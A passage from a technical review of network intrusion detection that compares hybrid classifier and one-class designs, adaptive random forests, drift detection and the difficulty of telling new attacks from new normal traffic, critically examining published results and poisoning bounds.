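The two stages are probably not independent, because both usually use the same features. If they aren't, the pair's recall could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, depending on how many attacks both stages detect. The false-alarm rate could only be between 1% and 1.1%, so the pair has almost the same false alarms as the one-class detector alone.

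On a network with a million flows a day, 100 of them from an unseen attack, the classifier alone would raise 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The pair would raise 64 true alarms and about 11,000 false ones. That is about 185 more false alarms for each additional attack flow caught.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Zaro's random forest caught 76.2% of attacks from families left out of its training, while the better of two one-class detectors caught 10.5% of attacks. If those rates applied to the same attacks and the two models' errors were independent, raising an alert when either model flagged a flow would catch 78.7% of attacks, with about twice the forest's false alarms. Lowering the forest's threshold until it flagged 2% of normal flows might catch more. A fair test of the pair would compare it with the classifier alone at the same total false-alarm rate.

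Raising an alarm when either stage flags a flow is one of several possible rules. *Hybrid IDS Using Signature-Based and Anomaly-Based Detection* (2026), a conceptual overview, describes systems in which several detectors decide independently and a higher-level rule combines their decisions. If the rule required both stages to flag a flow, the pair in the example would have a false-alarm rate of 0.001% but would catch only 6% of unseen attacks.

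Alqahtani (2023), in *The Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats in Software Defined Networks*, tested both stages, an XGBoost classifier and a one-class SVM, separately and together. The test used slow network scans on a simulated network of four computers. The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 attack flows |
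|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 96% | 99% | 1 |
| One-class SVM alone | 97% | 81% | 23 |
| Both | 98% | 90% | 11 |

Adding the one-class SVM to XGBoost caught two more attack flows in every hundred and added about ten false alarms. The table shows 11 false alarms for the pair and 23 for the SVM alone. Alqahtani expected the classifier to reduce the one-class detector's false alarms, but it cannot cancel an alarm when either stage can raise one, so the SVM in the pair must have differed from the one tested alone, in its settings or its data.

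### How an adaptive random forest learns

A fixed classifier goes out of date just as a fixed boundary does, so some systems pair the one-class detector with a classifier that keeps learning. *Adaptive random forests for evolving data stream classification* (Gomes, Bifet and colleagues, 2017) introduced the adaptive random forest, a classifier of this kind that many researchers now use. *OpenWoud* (2026), which presents a design for running it on specialised hardware, describes it as state of the art for changing data.

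An ordinary random forest needs several passes over a stored dataset. An adaptive random forest sees each flow once. It takes these steps:

1. Every tree predicts the flow's label. When the true label arrives, the forest updates its record of each tree's accuracy.
2. For each tree, the forest draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6 and gives the flow that much weight in training. The numbers differ between trees, so the trees grow differently.
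3. The flow passes down the tree to a leaf, which updates its counts of labels and feature values. From time to time the leaf checks whether to split in two, considering only a random subset of the features.
4. A drift detector, such as ADWIN, monitors each tree's errors. At a lenient threshold it gives a warning, and the forest starts growing a new tree in the background. If the errors pass a stricter threshold, the background tree replaces the old one.

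To classify a new flow, the trees vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the tree's accuracy since it joined the forest.

A leaf can't go back to earlier flows, so it has to know when it has seen enough of them to choose a good split. It compares the two best features by information gain, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label. The leaf splits if the best feature leads by more than

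ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of flows it has counted and δ is the accepted risk of choosing wrongly. This form is for two classes. With δ = 10⁻⁷, the required lead is 0.20 after 200 flows and 0.063 after 2,000.

When attacks are rare, weighting votes by accuracy gives almost full voting power to a tree that classifies all traffic as normal. Gomes and colleagues advise weighting votes equally where accuracy is a poor measure.

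Across 15 datasets, Gomes and colleagues found an average accuracy of 85.19% for the full method and 79.42% for a version with equal votes and no drift detection. Growing replacement trees in the background made little difference, as a version that started each replacement from nothing scored 85.26%. On KDD'99, the only intrusion dataset among the 15, accuracy was 99.97% with or without drift detection, so that dataset hardly tests adaptation.

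These results assume that the true label of each flow arrives before the next flow does. When the researchers delayed every label by 1,000 events, average accuracy fell from 85.19% to 80.45%. On the artificial dataset with the fastest drift, it fell from 72.36% to 29.12%. On KDD'99, it fell to 98.72%, below the 99.53% of a simpler set of trees without drift detection. At a million flows a day, 1,000 events take about 86 seconds, far less time than an analyst needs to investigate an alarm.

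### Recovery without replacing trees

The forest may adapt mostly through ordinary learning in its existing trees, although replacing outdated trees is the best-known part of the method. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) made sudden changes in an artificial stream and replayed each one with different parts of the forest switched off. Updates to the leaves of existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, the first tree replacement for 0.71%, and later replacements for 0.56%.

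The forest can recover so quickly that a separate monitor never detects the change. Minato and colleagues ran a monitor that adds up errors above the usual rate and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On a cautious setting, it detected none of 100 changes that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 49 when tree replacement was switched off. An operator could instead watch the number of trees the forest replaces, though it also replaces some when nothing has changed.

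A low error rate in the classifier does not show that normal traffic has stayed the same. This matters to an operator who wants to know when traffic has shifted, for example to decide whether to refit the one-class detector.

### Alqahtani's adaptive pair

In *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks*, Alqahtani (2024) placed an online one-class SVM behind an adaptive random forest. In a software-defined network, a central controller sets the rules by which switches forward traffic, so a detector connected to the controller can observe the whole network. Alqahtani's system is meant to catch advanced persistent threats, intruders who may stay for months and keep their traffic low to avoid attention.

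The forest has seven trees and considers up to five features at each split. If the forest labels a flow as an attack, the administrator gets an alarm. Otherwise the flow goes to the one-class SVM, which trains on normal traffic and updates by stochastic gradient descent, with ν = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. ADWIN monitors both stages for drift.

Alqahtani tested the system on four datasets:

- DAPT 2020 simulates a persistent intrusion over five days. The first day is normal. On later days the attackers scan the network, break in, move between computers and send data out.
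- The APT-SDN dataset, which Alqahtani created, contains slow scans that try to work out the switches' forwarding rules.
- InSDN contains floods, web attacks, botnet traffic and other common attacks on a software-defined network.
- CICIDS2017 has different attacks on each day, with the labelling faults described earlier.

The table compares ADWIN, which monitors errors, with the kdq-tree, which compares old and new traffic without labels.

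| Dataset | Accuracy, ADWIN | Accuracy, kdq-tree | Precision, ADWIN | Precision, kdq-tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT 2020 | 98.7% | 83% | 98.6% | 84% |
| APT-SDN | 99% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| InSDN | 94% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| CICIDS2017 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |

The kdq-tree's precision on CICIDS2017 is uncertain, because the text of Alqahtani's thesis gives 99% for the same test and its table gives 86%.

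The main evidence for adaptation comes from the DAPT 2020 dataset. A fixed pair of an ordinary random forest and a one-class SVM, trained in one batch, had an accuracy of 72%. The adaptive pair's accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with ADWIN and 11 points higher with the kdq-tree.

### What produced the gain on DAPT 2020

The size of the gain depends on the fixed pair used for comparison. Alqahtani's earlier pair, with XGBoost and ν = 0.001, reached 81% on DAPT 2020 without adaptation. On InSDN it scored 97%, higher than the adaptive pair's 94%.

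The best result also depends on true labels. ADWIN needs them to track prediction errors, and the forest needs them to learn from each flow. Alqahtani tried six other error-based drift detectors on DAPT 2020, and all seven, including ADWIN, scored between 98.4% and 98.7%. The scores may be so close because, as Minato and colleagues' results suggest, the forest recovers mostly by learning from each labelled flow and less by replacing trees when a detector signals drift.

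By the same reasoning, the kdq-tree version should have scored nearly as well if its forest had also learned from every flow. Its accuracy was much lower, possibly because the forest updated only after a drift signal. The kdq-tree can detect a change without labels, but a forest still needs them to learn what the new traffic is. Zha and colleagues also trigger updates without labels, using two indicators calculated from clusters of traffic.

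The results don't show how well the system detects unknown attacks. Alqahtani merged all attacks into one class and reported recall for the whole class. When labels arrive immediately, an attack is unknown only for its first few flows. If an attack consists of 1,000 flows, and the forest misses the first 20 and then learns to recognise the rest, its recall on that attack is 98%. In a real intrusion, those 20 flows might include the break-in, and nobody would have labelled them in time.

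The tests also did not isolate changes in normal behaviour, which are the main difficulty for a one-class detector. Alqahtani chose the datasets because their attacks change. Alqahtani states that the system has not been tested on drift from new services, added or removed devices, or a change in the number of users, and leaves this to future work.

The setting ν = 0.2 also seems hard to reconcile with the published results. The earlier analysis of the gradient update showed that an online one-class SVM tends to flag a share ν of the flows it learns from, here one in five. If it flagged normal flows at that rate in the test, the pair's false-alarm rate would be at least about 20%. But the published accuracy, recall and precision on DAPT 2020 imply a rate of about 1.4%, so the SVM must have flagged very few of the normal flows that reached it. Perhaps Alqahtani set a separate, looser threshold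 for alarms, or perhaps the second stage hardly affected the results. Alqahtani does not report the adaptive forest's scores without the SVM, which would show how much the second stage contributed.

On InSDN, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 30%, which is consistent with an SVM that flags at least one normal flow in five. Accuracy is still 94% because attacks make up 80% of that dataset. A detector that flagged every flow would have 80% accuracy and perfect recall.

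The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can keep up with changing attacks if it promptly receives correct labels, but only weak evidence that the one-class stage helps or that the two stages together would cope with changing normal traffic.

### A fixed pair tested on held-out attacks

In *An Interpretable Hybrid Framework for Principal Component Analysis–Extreme Gradient Boosting*, Abdullah, Hameed and colleagues (2025) tested a one-class detector paired with a classifier on attacks missing from the training data. Their pipeline reduces the features to about 10 to 12 with PCA, then applies XGBoost. If XGBoost gives an attack probability of at least about 0.4, the system reports a known attack. Otherwise, it uses a one-class SVM trained on benign flows to check for a possible zero-day. The pipeline does not adapt after training, and the researchers list online learning as future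 work.

They used 35,179 flows from UNSW-NB15 and left out one attack family at a time. Recall on the omitted family averaged 82%. Recall was 99% for reconnaissance, 89% for exploits and 25% for fuzzers, which send malformed input to make a program fail. It was 100% for backdoors and worms, but those tests had only one and five flows, respectively. Precision was 100% for every family, probably because each test set contained only attacks, in which case the tests could not measure false alarms.

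Abdullah and colleagues credit the pair with better detection of new attacks, but they did not report how XGBoost alone performed on the omitted families, which is the comparison needed to support this. The pair had a higher F1 on each omitted family than a random forest and two other classifiers. XGBoost alone might still have caught most of the omitted attacks by their resemblance to other families, as classifiers did in some of the earlier experiments.

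In the test with all families included, XGBoost alone and XGBoost paired with the one-class SVM each made 164 errors on 7,036 flows. The SVM either changed nothing or corrected as many errors as it introduced. Of the pair's errors, 78 were false alarms on 1,925 normal flows, a rate of 4.1%.

The published description does not make clear what the SVM did. In the text, it classifies every flow that XGBoost is not confident about. The pseudocode calculates the SVM's score but never uses it, and reports every such flow as a zero-day. Run as written, it would flag nearly all normal traffic. The researchers also set the SVM's expected share of outliers to the share of attacks in the data, about 73%. If they used that number as ν, the SVM would reject most normal flows too. Neither version is consistent with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, so the system they tested probably differed from the description.

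### A one-class learner that asks for labels

*A Stream Learning Intrusion Detection System for Concept Drifting Network Traffic* (Horchulhack, Viegas and Andreoni Lopez, 2022) describes a system in which only the classifier raises alarms. The one-class learner identifies flows unlike those the classifier has trained on and sends them to a person for labelling.

The classifier is a single tree of the kind used in an adaptive random forest. The one-class learner is a set of half-space trees, an online method related to the isolation forest. It trains on the same flows as the classifier, including attacks, so a high score means the flow is unfamiliar to the classifier. When the score reaches a threshold, the system requests a label. It then updates the classifier with the flow and its label, and the one-class learner with the flow alone.

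With this arrangement, an unfamiliar but harmless flow triggers a request for a label instead of a false alarm. This may not save the analyst much work, since finding the right label can take as long as investigating an alarm. But an operator can postpone label requests or answer only a sample of them, which would be risky with alarms. The disadvantage is that an unfamiliar attack causes no alarm until someone has labelled enough of its flows for the classifier to learn it.

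Horchulhack and colleagues tested the system on half an hour of simulated traffic. The attackers began with port scans, switched to scanning applications after ten minutes, and started probing those applications for weaknesses ten minutes later. Without updates, the classifier's accuracy fell when the attacks changed. Retraining every minute on all the labelled traffic restored accuracy about a minute after each change.

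The table shows their system's results at two thresholds. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on attacks and the share of normal flows accepted as normal.

| Threshold for requesting a label | Share of flows labelled | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 48% | 95.49% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 94.46% |

Horchulhack and colleagues' figures show that the lower threshold needs more labels, although they describe it as needing fewer. A lower threshold should increase the number of label requests because it makes more flows count as unfamiliar. The extra labels did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the classifier learned little from many of the additional flows.

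Cutting labels by 52% is useful in an experiment but far from enough in practice. With a million flows a day, the system would still need 480,000 labels. The simulated normal traffic also stayed the same throughout, so the test doesn't show how many label requests a new backup program or another change in normal behaviour would cause.

*UNAD+* (2026) uses several unsupervised detectors, rather than people, to label flows as benign or attack. A classifier then trains on these pseudo-labels to refine the results and reduce false alarms. The system was designed to detect unknown attacks and was tested on CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD.

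A second stage that can dismiss the first stage's alarms changes both the false-alarm rate and recall. Suppose the first stage catches 60% of unseen attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the second dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 20% of the true ones. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and recall to 48%, which may be a good trade for an operator. But the classifier is trained only on pseudo-labels from the detectors it is supposed to correct. It can correct scattered mistakes, such as a few flagged flows among thousands of similar accepted ones. If the detectors flag all the traffic from a harmless new program, however, none of the pseudo-labels will show that this traffic is harmless.

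### What the designs need from analysts

Every design that raises alarms needs someone to investigate them. The designs differ more in the labels they need for learning.

| Design | Labels before use | Labels during use |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues' fixed pair | Normal flows and known attacks | None until someone retrains it |
| Alqahtani's pair with ADWIN | Normal flows and known attacks | Every flow, soon after it arrives |
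| Alqahtani's pair with the kdq-tree | Normal flows and known attacks | None to detect drift, but the forest needs them to learn |
| Horchulhack and colleagues' system | Normal flows and known attacks | Unfamiliar flows, 48% to 60% of traffic in the test |
| *UNAD+* | No labelled attacks for its first stage | Pseudo-labels from the first stage |

No operator can label every flow. Analysts mostly examine alarms, so in the example at the start of this section they would label about 1.1% of traffic. The operator could then label every other flow as normal and train the forest on both sets of labels.

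Whether the forest learns a new attack this way depends on how much of the attack the pair already catches. In that example, the pair flags 64 of 100 flows from an unseen attack. If all 100 look alike, they reach the same leaf of a tree, which then holds 64 examples labelled as attacks and 36 labelled as normal. The leaf will classify later flows like these as attacks, and the forest will catch them without the one-class detector.

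If the one-class detector caught only 20% of the attack, the pair would flag 28 flows. The leaf would hold 28 attack labels and 72 normal ones, so the forest would learn to classify the attack as benign. An analyst who confirms one of the alarms can prevent this by finding the other flows from the same source and correcting their labels. This lengthens the investigation, but it is needed only once per attack and gives the forest examples that both stages missed.

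## Telling a new attack from new normal behaviour

An analyst can determine whether traffic is an attack by finding out who sent it and why, but a detector that updates itself without labels has only the traffic. When it receives flows unlike any in its training data, it must either learn them as normal or keep flagging them, and the flow records may not contain enough information to make the right choice.

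### Two histories, one set of flows

Suppose a detector has been trained on a month of clean traffic. The following Monday, 40 office computers start uploading about 200 megabytes each to an unfamiliar outside address at 2 a.m. every night. The detector should learn to accept the uploads if they come from a backup program the company has installed, but keep flagging them if an intruder is stealing files.

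If the flow records are identical in the two histories, no update rule that uses only those records can be right in both, because it gets the same input and makes the same decision. A rule that chooses at random, accepting the uploads with probability p, is wrong with probability 1 − p if they are backups and p if they are theft. These probabilities add up to 1, so in one of the histories the rule is wrong at least half the time. Another year of uploads that are identical in both histories, a better kernel or a larger neural network would not change this.

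Drift detectors have the same limit. In both histories, a detector would report a change in P(x) that Monday without showing which had happened. In other cases it would report nothing, because without labels a test can detect only drift that changes P(x), as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme example of all cats becoming "dogs" and all dogs becoming "cats" while the inputs stay the same, a change nobody could detect from the inputs. On a network, this could happen after the remote-desktop ban described earlier, if an intruder's sessions replaced those of the staff. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls such drift harder to observe and more damaging than a shift in the data alone.

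Knowing how often such a change comes from new software and how often from theft would help. If 99 of every 100 changes are new software, a rule that accepts every change is right 99% of the time, but it also accepts every theft. The 99% figure also has to come from a source other than the unlabelled traffic.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) studied the general task of finding a new class in unlabelled data while the known classes also change, in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*. Without an assumption about how the known classes' old and new data are related, no method can guarantee better accuracy than chance. They proved that this limit remains even under a condition that is sufficient when only the proportions of the known classes change. For any method, there is a case where a perfect rule exists but the method's expected error is at least 50%.

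Even if normal traffic stays the same, unlabelled data do not reveal how many attacks there are. Let f₀ be the distribution of normal flows and f₁ that of a new attack, which makes up 1% of traffic. Then

0.99f₀ + 0.01f₁ = 0.98f₀ + 0.02(½f₀ + ½f₁)

The right-hand side describes a network where 2% of flows are attacks and half of those look exactly like normal traffic. Both networks produce the same data, so telling them apart requires an further assumption. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) describes three kinds: that the class shares are known, that the new class is separable from the old ones, or, more weakly, that no class is partly a mixture of the others.

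### Assumptions that would settle the question

Chaudhari and colleagues assume that a perfect boundary exists between the new class and the known ones, and that every kind of known example that appears later had some chance of appearing in the old data. On a network, these assumptions would let a detector treat any flow that could not have come from the old normal traffic as an attack. This works if an existing backup program runs more often, but fails if the program is new to the company, because its flows had no chance of appearing in the old data.

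Changes in known classes can make a new class much harder to detect, even when both assumptions hold approximately. In a test on photographs of scenes, the new class made up about 7% of the images. When the known classes also changed, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 100% to 54% for a classifier trained to distinguish old data from new. For Chaudhari and colleagues' method, CoLOR, it fell from 99% to 91%. Existing methods also did much worse as the new class became rarer, so they may do poorly on networks where one flow in 10,000 is an attack.

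Other methods make assumptions about how attacks behave. A common one is that attacks are rare, so traffic that becomes common must be normal. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) uses a version of this assumption in AnDri, a method for time series such as heart recordings, in which the normal pattern changes when a person starts running. AnDri compares new data only with patterns that have been frequent recently. If none of the known patterns fits, it clusters the recent data, and a cluster above a minimum size becomes a new normal pattern. If there is no such cluster, AnDri treats the data as anomalous for the time being.

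An infected computer that contacts its controller once a minute sends 1,440 similar flows a day, enough to form a cluster. Park and colleagues acknowledge that recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal pattern. They call this problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and consider it inherent whenever drift and anomalies occur together.

A detector could instead assume that attacks are brief and accept new traffic only after it has lasted, say, two weeks. Every new service would then cause two weeks of false alarms. The detector would also eventually accept traffic from an intruder who stayed as long as the Oracle attackers, who were active for about seven weeks before the extortion emails. A harmless move of files to a new server might be over in a night and never be accepted as normal.

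A tight new cluster of flows could be an attack or normal behaviour, because attack tools, backup programs and status checks all often produce many similar flows. AnDri treats a large cluster as evidence of normal behaviour. An intruder typing commands by hand may produce no cluster at all.

The number of affected machines can also be misleading. New software often reaches many computers at once, while an intrusion may begin on one, but a careful company tries new software on one computer first, and a worm or a malicious software update can reach hundreds. Each of these assumptions may still be useful evidence, but an intruder who knows which behaviour the detector accepts can try to imitate it.

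### How updates absorb an attack

A detector that learns from unlabelled traffic includes any undetected attack in its estimate of normal behaviour. In the earlier one-feature example, normal values follow N(0, 1), the attack's values follow N(3, 1), and the detector flags values more than 2.576 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose it now recalculates the mean and standard deviation from recent traffic that includes the attack.

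| Attack's share of the new training data | Attacks caught after the update | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.1% |

Updating the detector on attack flows pulls the mean towards them and widens the boundary. The wider boundary also reduces false alarms, so an operator who monitors only the number of alarms might think the update had improved the detector.

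To keep attacks out of the training data, the operator could train only on flows that the current detector accepts. This excludes the most unusual attack flows, but about a third of the attack in this example lies inside the boundary and would still be included. The filter also removes the tails of normal traffic, so even without attacks, one update would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.3%, and repeated updates would raise it further. The detector could also never learn to accept a new backup program whose flows all fall outside the boundary, and changes of this kind cause the most false alarms.

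A slow intruder is the hardest case. A few connections a day barely change P(x), so a drift detector is unlikely to react. They may not form a cluster or trigger the repeated alarms that would persuade an analyst to investigate. If they resemble normal traffic, the one-class detector accepts them from the start. Over several months the operator may retrain many times on data that include the intruder's traffic, and a waiting period before each update would only delay the problem. If the intruder arrived before the first training, there is no clean period to compare with.

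### Limits on the influence of hostile data

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far hostile data can shift a simple detector that keeps learning. The detector stores the average of its training examples, called the centroid, and flags anything further from it than a fixed radius. They assumed the attacker knows everything about the detector and can add data but not alter what is already there.

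If the detector averages everything it has ever received, the amount of hostile data an attacker needs to shift the average grows exponentially with the size of the shift, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. If it averages only a fixed number of examples and nothing else limits the attacker, the shift grows in proportion to the amount of hostile data, without an upper limit, and Kloft and Laskov do not consider such a detector secure.

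A limit on the attacker's share of traffic changes the result. If hostile examples make up a share q of the data, the expected shift never exceeds

q / (1 − q)

radii, however long the attack lasts. The detector learns only from examples inside its radius, so each hostile one has a small effect. Normal examples pull the centroid back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. With q = 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii.

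This formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all normal examples. If a shift puts some of them outside the radius, they no longer pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. When the false-alarm rate exceeds the cap, the operator pauses the updates and reloads an earlier, safe version of the detector. With a cap of a, the limit becomes

(q + a(1 − q)) / ((1 − q)(1 − a))

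For q = 5% and a = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

A test of the theory used 2,950 real web requests and 69 attacks of 20 types. For the detector to accept an attack, hostile requests would have had to make up at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the data, depending on the attack type. In a simulation of one type with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, 14% was too little and 16% was enough. Such shares would be hard to reach on a busy public website but could be much easier to reach on a quiet internal server.

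To apply the cap, an operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. The estimate also requires examples known to be normal, which in the experiment came from a set of harmless requests kept aside for the purpose.

The proof assumes that the average of normal traffic doesn't change. A new backup program could push false alarms above the cap, which would stop the updates just when the detector needs one. The cap limits the damage hostile data can do, but a person still has to find out why false alarms rose.

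The limits also apply only to this detector. By the first formula, an intruder responsible for one flow in 10,000 could shift the centroid by at most about 0.0001 radii on average. A detector with a more flexible boundary can learn to accept a small region much sooner, as in the earlier gradient-update example, where it took 26 identical flows.

### Adapting only to confident cases

*When Normality Shifts* introduces RTTAD, which adapts a detector to unlabelled test data while trying to keep anomalies out of the update. An autoencoder first trains on normal examples. It learns to rebuild each example from a partly masked version, and also to predict the network's internal description of the full example. The method then adapts in rounds:

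1. It scores the test examples and selects those with the most clearly low or high scores as "pseudo-normal" and "pseudo-anomalous".
2. It trains the network to rebuild the pseudo-normal examples better and the pseudo-anomalous ones worse.
3. It pulls each pseudo-normal example towards its three nearest known normal examples and pushes each pseudo-anomalous one away from its own three.
4. It adds the pseudo-normal examples to the known normal ones and starts again, until too few confident examples remain.

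The researchers used 15 datasets, most of them medical and none of network traffic. Each test set included new clusters of normal examples. The table gives the average AUC for RTTAD and for versions of it with parts removed.

| Version | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Full RTTAD | 84.1% |
| No adaptation at test time | 78.3% |
| Adaptation without the task of predicting the internal description | 68.0% |
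| Adaptation to the test examples without retaining earlier normal patterns | 65.9% |
| Adaptation without the pull and push between neighbours | 64.3% |

Removing any of these three safeguards made adaptation worse than leaving the detector unchanged. This is good evidence that careless updates do harm, although the gain from the full method is modest.

RTTAD works if low scores reliably indicate normal examples and high scores indicate anomalies. The flows of a new backup program would probably get high scores, and the method would then push them further from normal traffic. It made a similar mistake on a dataset of handwritten digits, where only 7% of the pseudo-anomalous examples in the first round were real anomalies, and none were in the next three. The AUC still rose from 41% to 73%, probably because all the pseudo-normal labels were correct.

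RTTAD also uses the share of anomalies in the test data to turn its scores into final decisions. The researchers knew this share because their datasets are labelled. Anomalies made up about 1% to 36% of the full datasets and a larger share of the test sets, which contained all the anomalies but only some of the normal examples. A network operator doesn't know this share and, as the equation with f₀ and f₁ shows, cannot work it out from unlabelled traffic alone.

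### Using old attacks to label new traffic

Mousavipour and colleagues get their extra information from labelled attacks. They train an autoencoder to give normal flows similar internal descriptions and attacks different ones. They then measure how similar each training flow is to the average normal flow, and fit one bell curve to the similarities of normal flows and another to those of attacks. A new flow gets the pseudo-label "normal" or "attack", depending on which curve makes its similarity more likely. Each half of the autoencoder produces its own pair of curves, and the method uses the pair whose curves differ more, as measured by KL divergence.

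When a test similar to OWAD's finds a shift, the method selects a small set of old and new flows that represents the shift. It freezes the current model as a "teacher" and trains a copy on the selected flows. An extra penalty, called knowledge distillation, keeps the copy's similarities between pairs of flows close to the teacher's. This reduces forgetting without an analyst labelling anything after the initial training.

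In tests on Kyoto-2006+, CICIDS2017 and CICDDoS2019, the method outperformed OWAD, and its F1 was up to 7.42% higher than that of SSF, which replays stored examples. The pseudo-labels rest on the assumption that new normal traffic resembles old normal traffic more than old attacks, and that new attacks resemble old attacks more than old normal traffic. Suppose normal flows have a mean similarity of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and attacks have a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new backup program with a similarity of 0.6 would count as an attack, while an intruder using a stolen password, with a similarity of 0.85, would count as normal. The update would then train the copy on both mistakes.

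The features in the tests on the two Canadian datasets also included encoded addresses, flow identifiers and times. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise the attacking machines, as may other models tested on CICIDS2017. That would be a kind of outside information, but it would help little against an attacker on a new machine.

### Detecting drift and new classes together

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) describes OWADD, a method that uses two copies of an autoencoder trained on a first batch of unlabelled data. One copy stays frozen and the other adapts. OWADD repeatedly compares random samples of the adaptive copy's reconstruction errors on new data with samples of its errors on earlier data. If the new errors are significantly larger in more than 30% of these comparisons, OWADD reports drift and retrains the adaptive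 copy on the new batch.

OWADD uses the frozen copy to identify examples from unknown classes, labelling an example as unknown if its reconstruction error is of a size that was rare in the first batch. The frozen copy changes only after somebody confirms that a new class has arrived and should count as known, so OWADD does not decide from the data which new classes to accept.

Komorniczak tested OWADD on 1,950 artificial streams. With nine new classes and the widest separation between classes, it accepted 85% of known examples and flagged 95% of unknown ones. With five new classes and the narrowest separation, it accepted 81% and flagged 42%. OWADD's balanced accuracy was among the best of the five methods compared. But rejecting 15% of known examples would mean about 150,000 false alarms for every million normal flows.

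The streams used to test whether OWADD recognises new classes contained no drift in the known classes. In the drift tests, the arrival of a new class counted as drift. Neither experiment therefore measured how well OWADD distinguishes a new class from drift in the known ones. All the drifts were sudden, and Komorniczak leaves gradual change to future work. Even a perfect version of OWADD could report only that a new class had arrived, and that class could be a backup program or an intrusion.

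### Information from outside the traffic

The simplest way to tell the backup program from the theft is to check whether anyone installed a backup program. Many companies keep a log of approved changes that lists dates and affected machines. As an invented example, suppose 1% of sudden changes in traffic are intrusions, and that a matching log entry exists for 90% of legitimate changes but, by coincidence, for only 1% of intrusions. With a matching entry, the chance of an intrusion falls to about 1 in 8,900. Without one, it rises to 9%. A single log entry can therefore be more useful than another month of flows. The entry should also state where the program sends data, because an intruder might start sending data out on the night of a planned installation.

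An asset inventory lists the devices on a network, their owners and what each is supposed to do. A nightly upload might be routine for a file server but strange for a door lock. The inventory also lets an operator train a separate detector for each type of device, which narrows each detector's task. It is less helpful for an ordinary office computer, which might legitimately do almost anything, and it goes out of date if nobody records new devices.

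Analysts can label a sample of the unfamiliar traffic, as they do for OWAD. One investigation might settle the label of thousands of similar flows, but the analyst has to find out which program sent them and who authorised it, because the flow records alone give the analyst only the information the detector had. Labels can also turn out to be wrong months later, so the operator should record which flows went into each update. If an intruder's flows were labelled normal, the operator could then remove them from an exact incremental SVM, but with most neural networks would have to go back to an earlier version and retrain.

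Running a frozen reference model beside the adaptive one makes gradual changes easier to find. Suppose the mean of a bell-shaped feature moves by 0.04 standard deviations a week. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between neighbouring weeks is about 0.016, well below the limit of 0.055 for samples of 1,000 flows. After 50 weeks the mean has moved 2 standard deviations, and the gap between the first and last weeks is 0.68. An adaptive model might follow the whole change without an alarm, while a model frozen in the first week would flag much of the later traffic.

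| Frozen model | Adaptive model | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Nothing beyond routine samples |
| Flags | Accepts | Whether someone approved the behaviour that the detector has learned |
| Flags | Flags | Whether the flow belongs to an attack or a new service |
| Accepts | Flags | Whether old behaviour has returned, and whether it is still allowed |

The frozen model cannot distinguish gradual data theft from a gradual change in working habits, but its baseline stays fixed, so either change remains visible until someone investigates. False alarms will increase as normal traffic drifts, so the operator should review groups of similar flows instead of single alarms, and eventually replace the model. Someone should check what changed before the model is replaced, because a new model trained during an undetected intrusion would include the intruder's traffic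 in its baseline.
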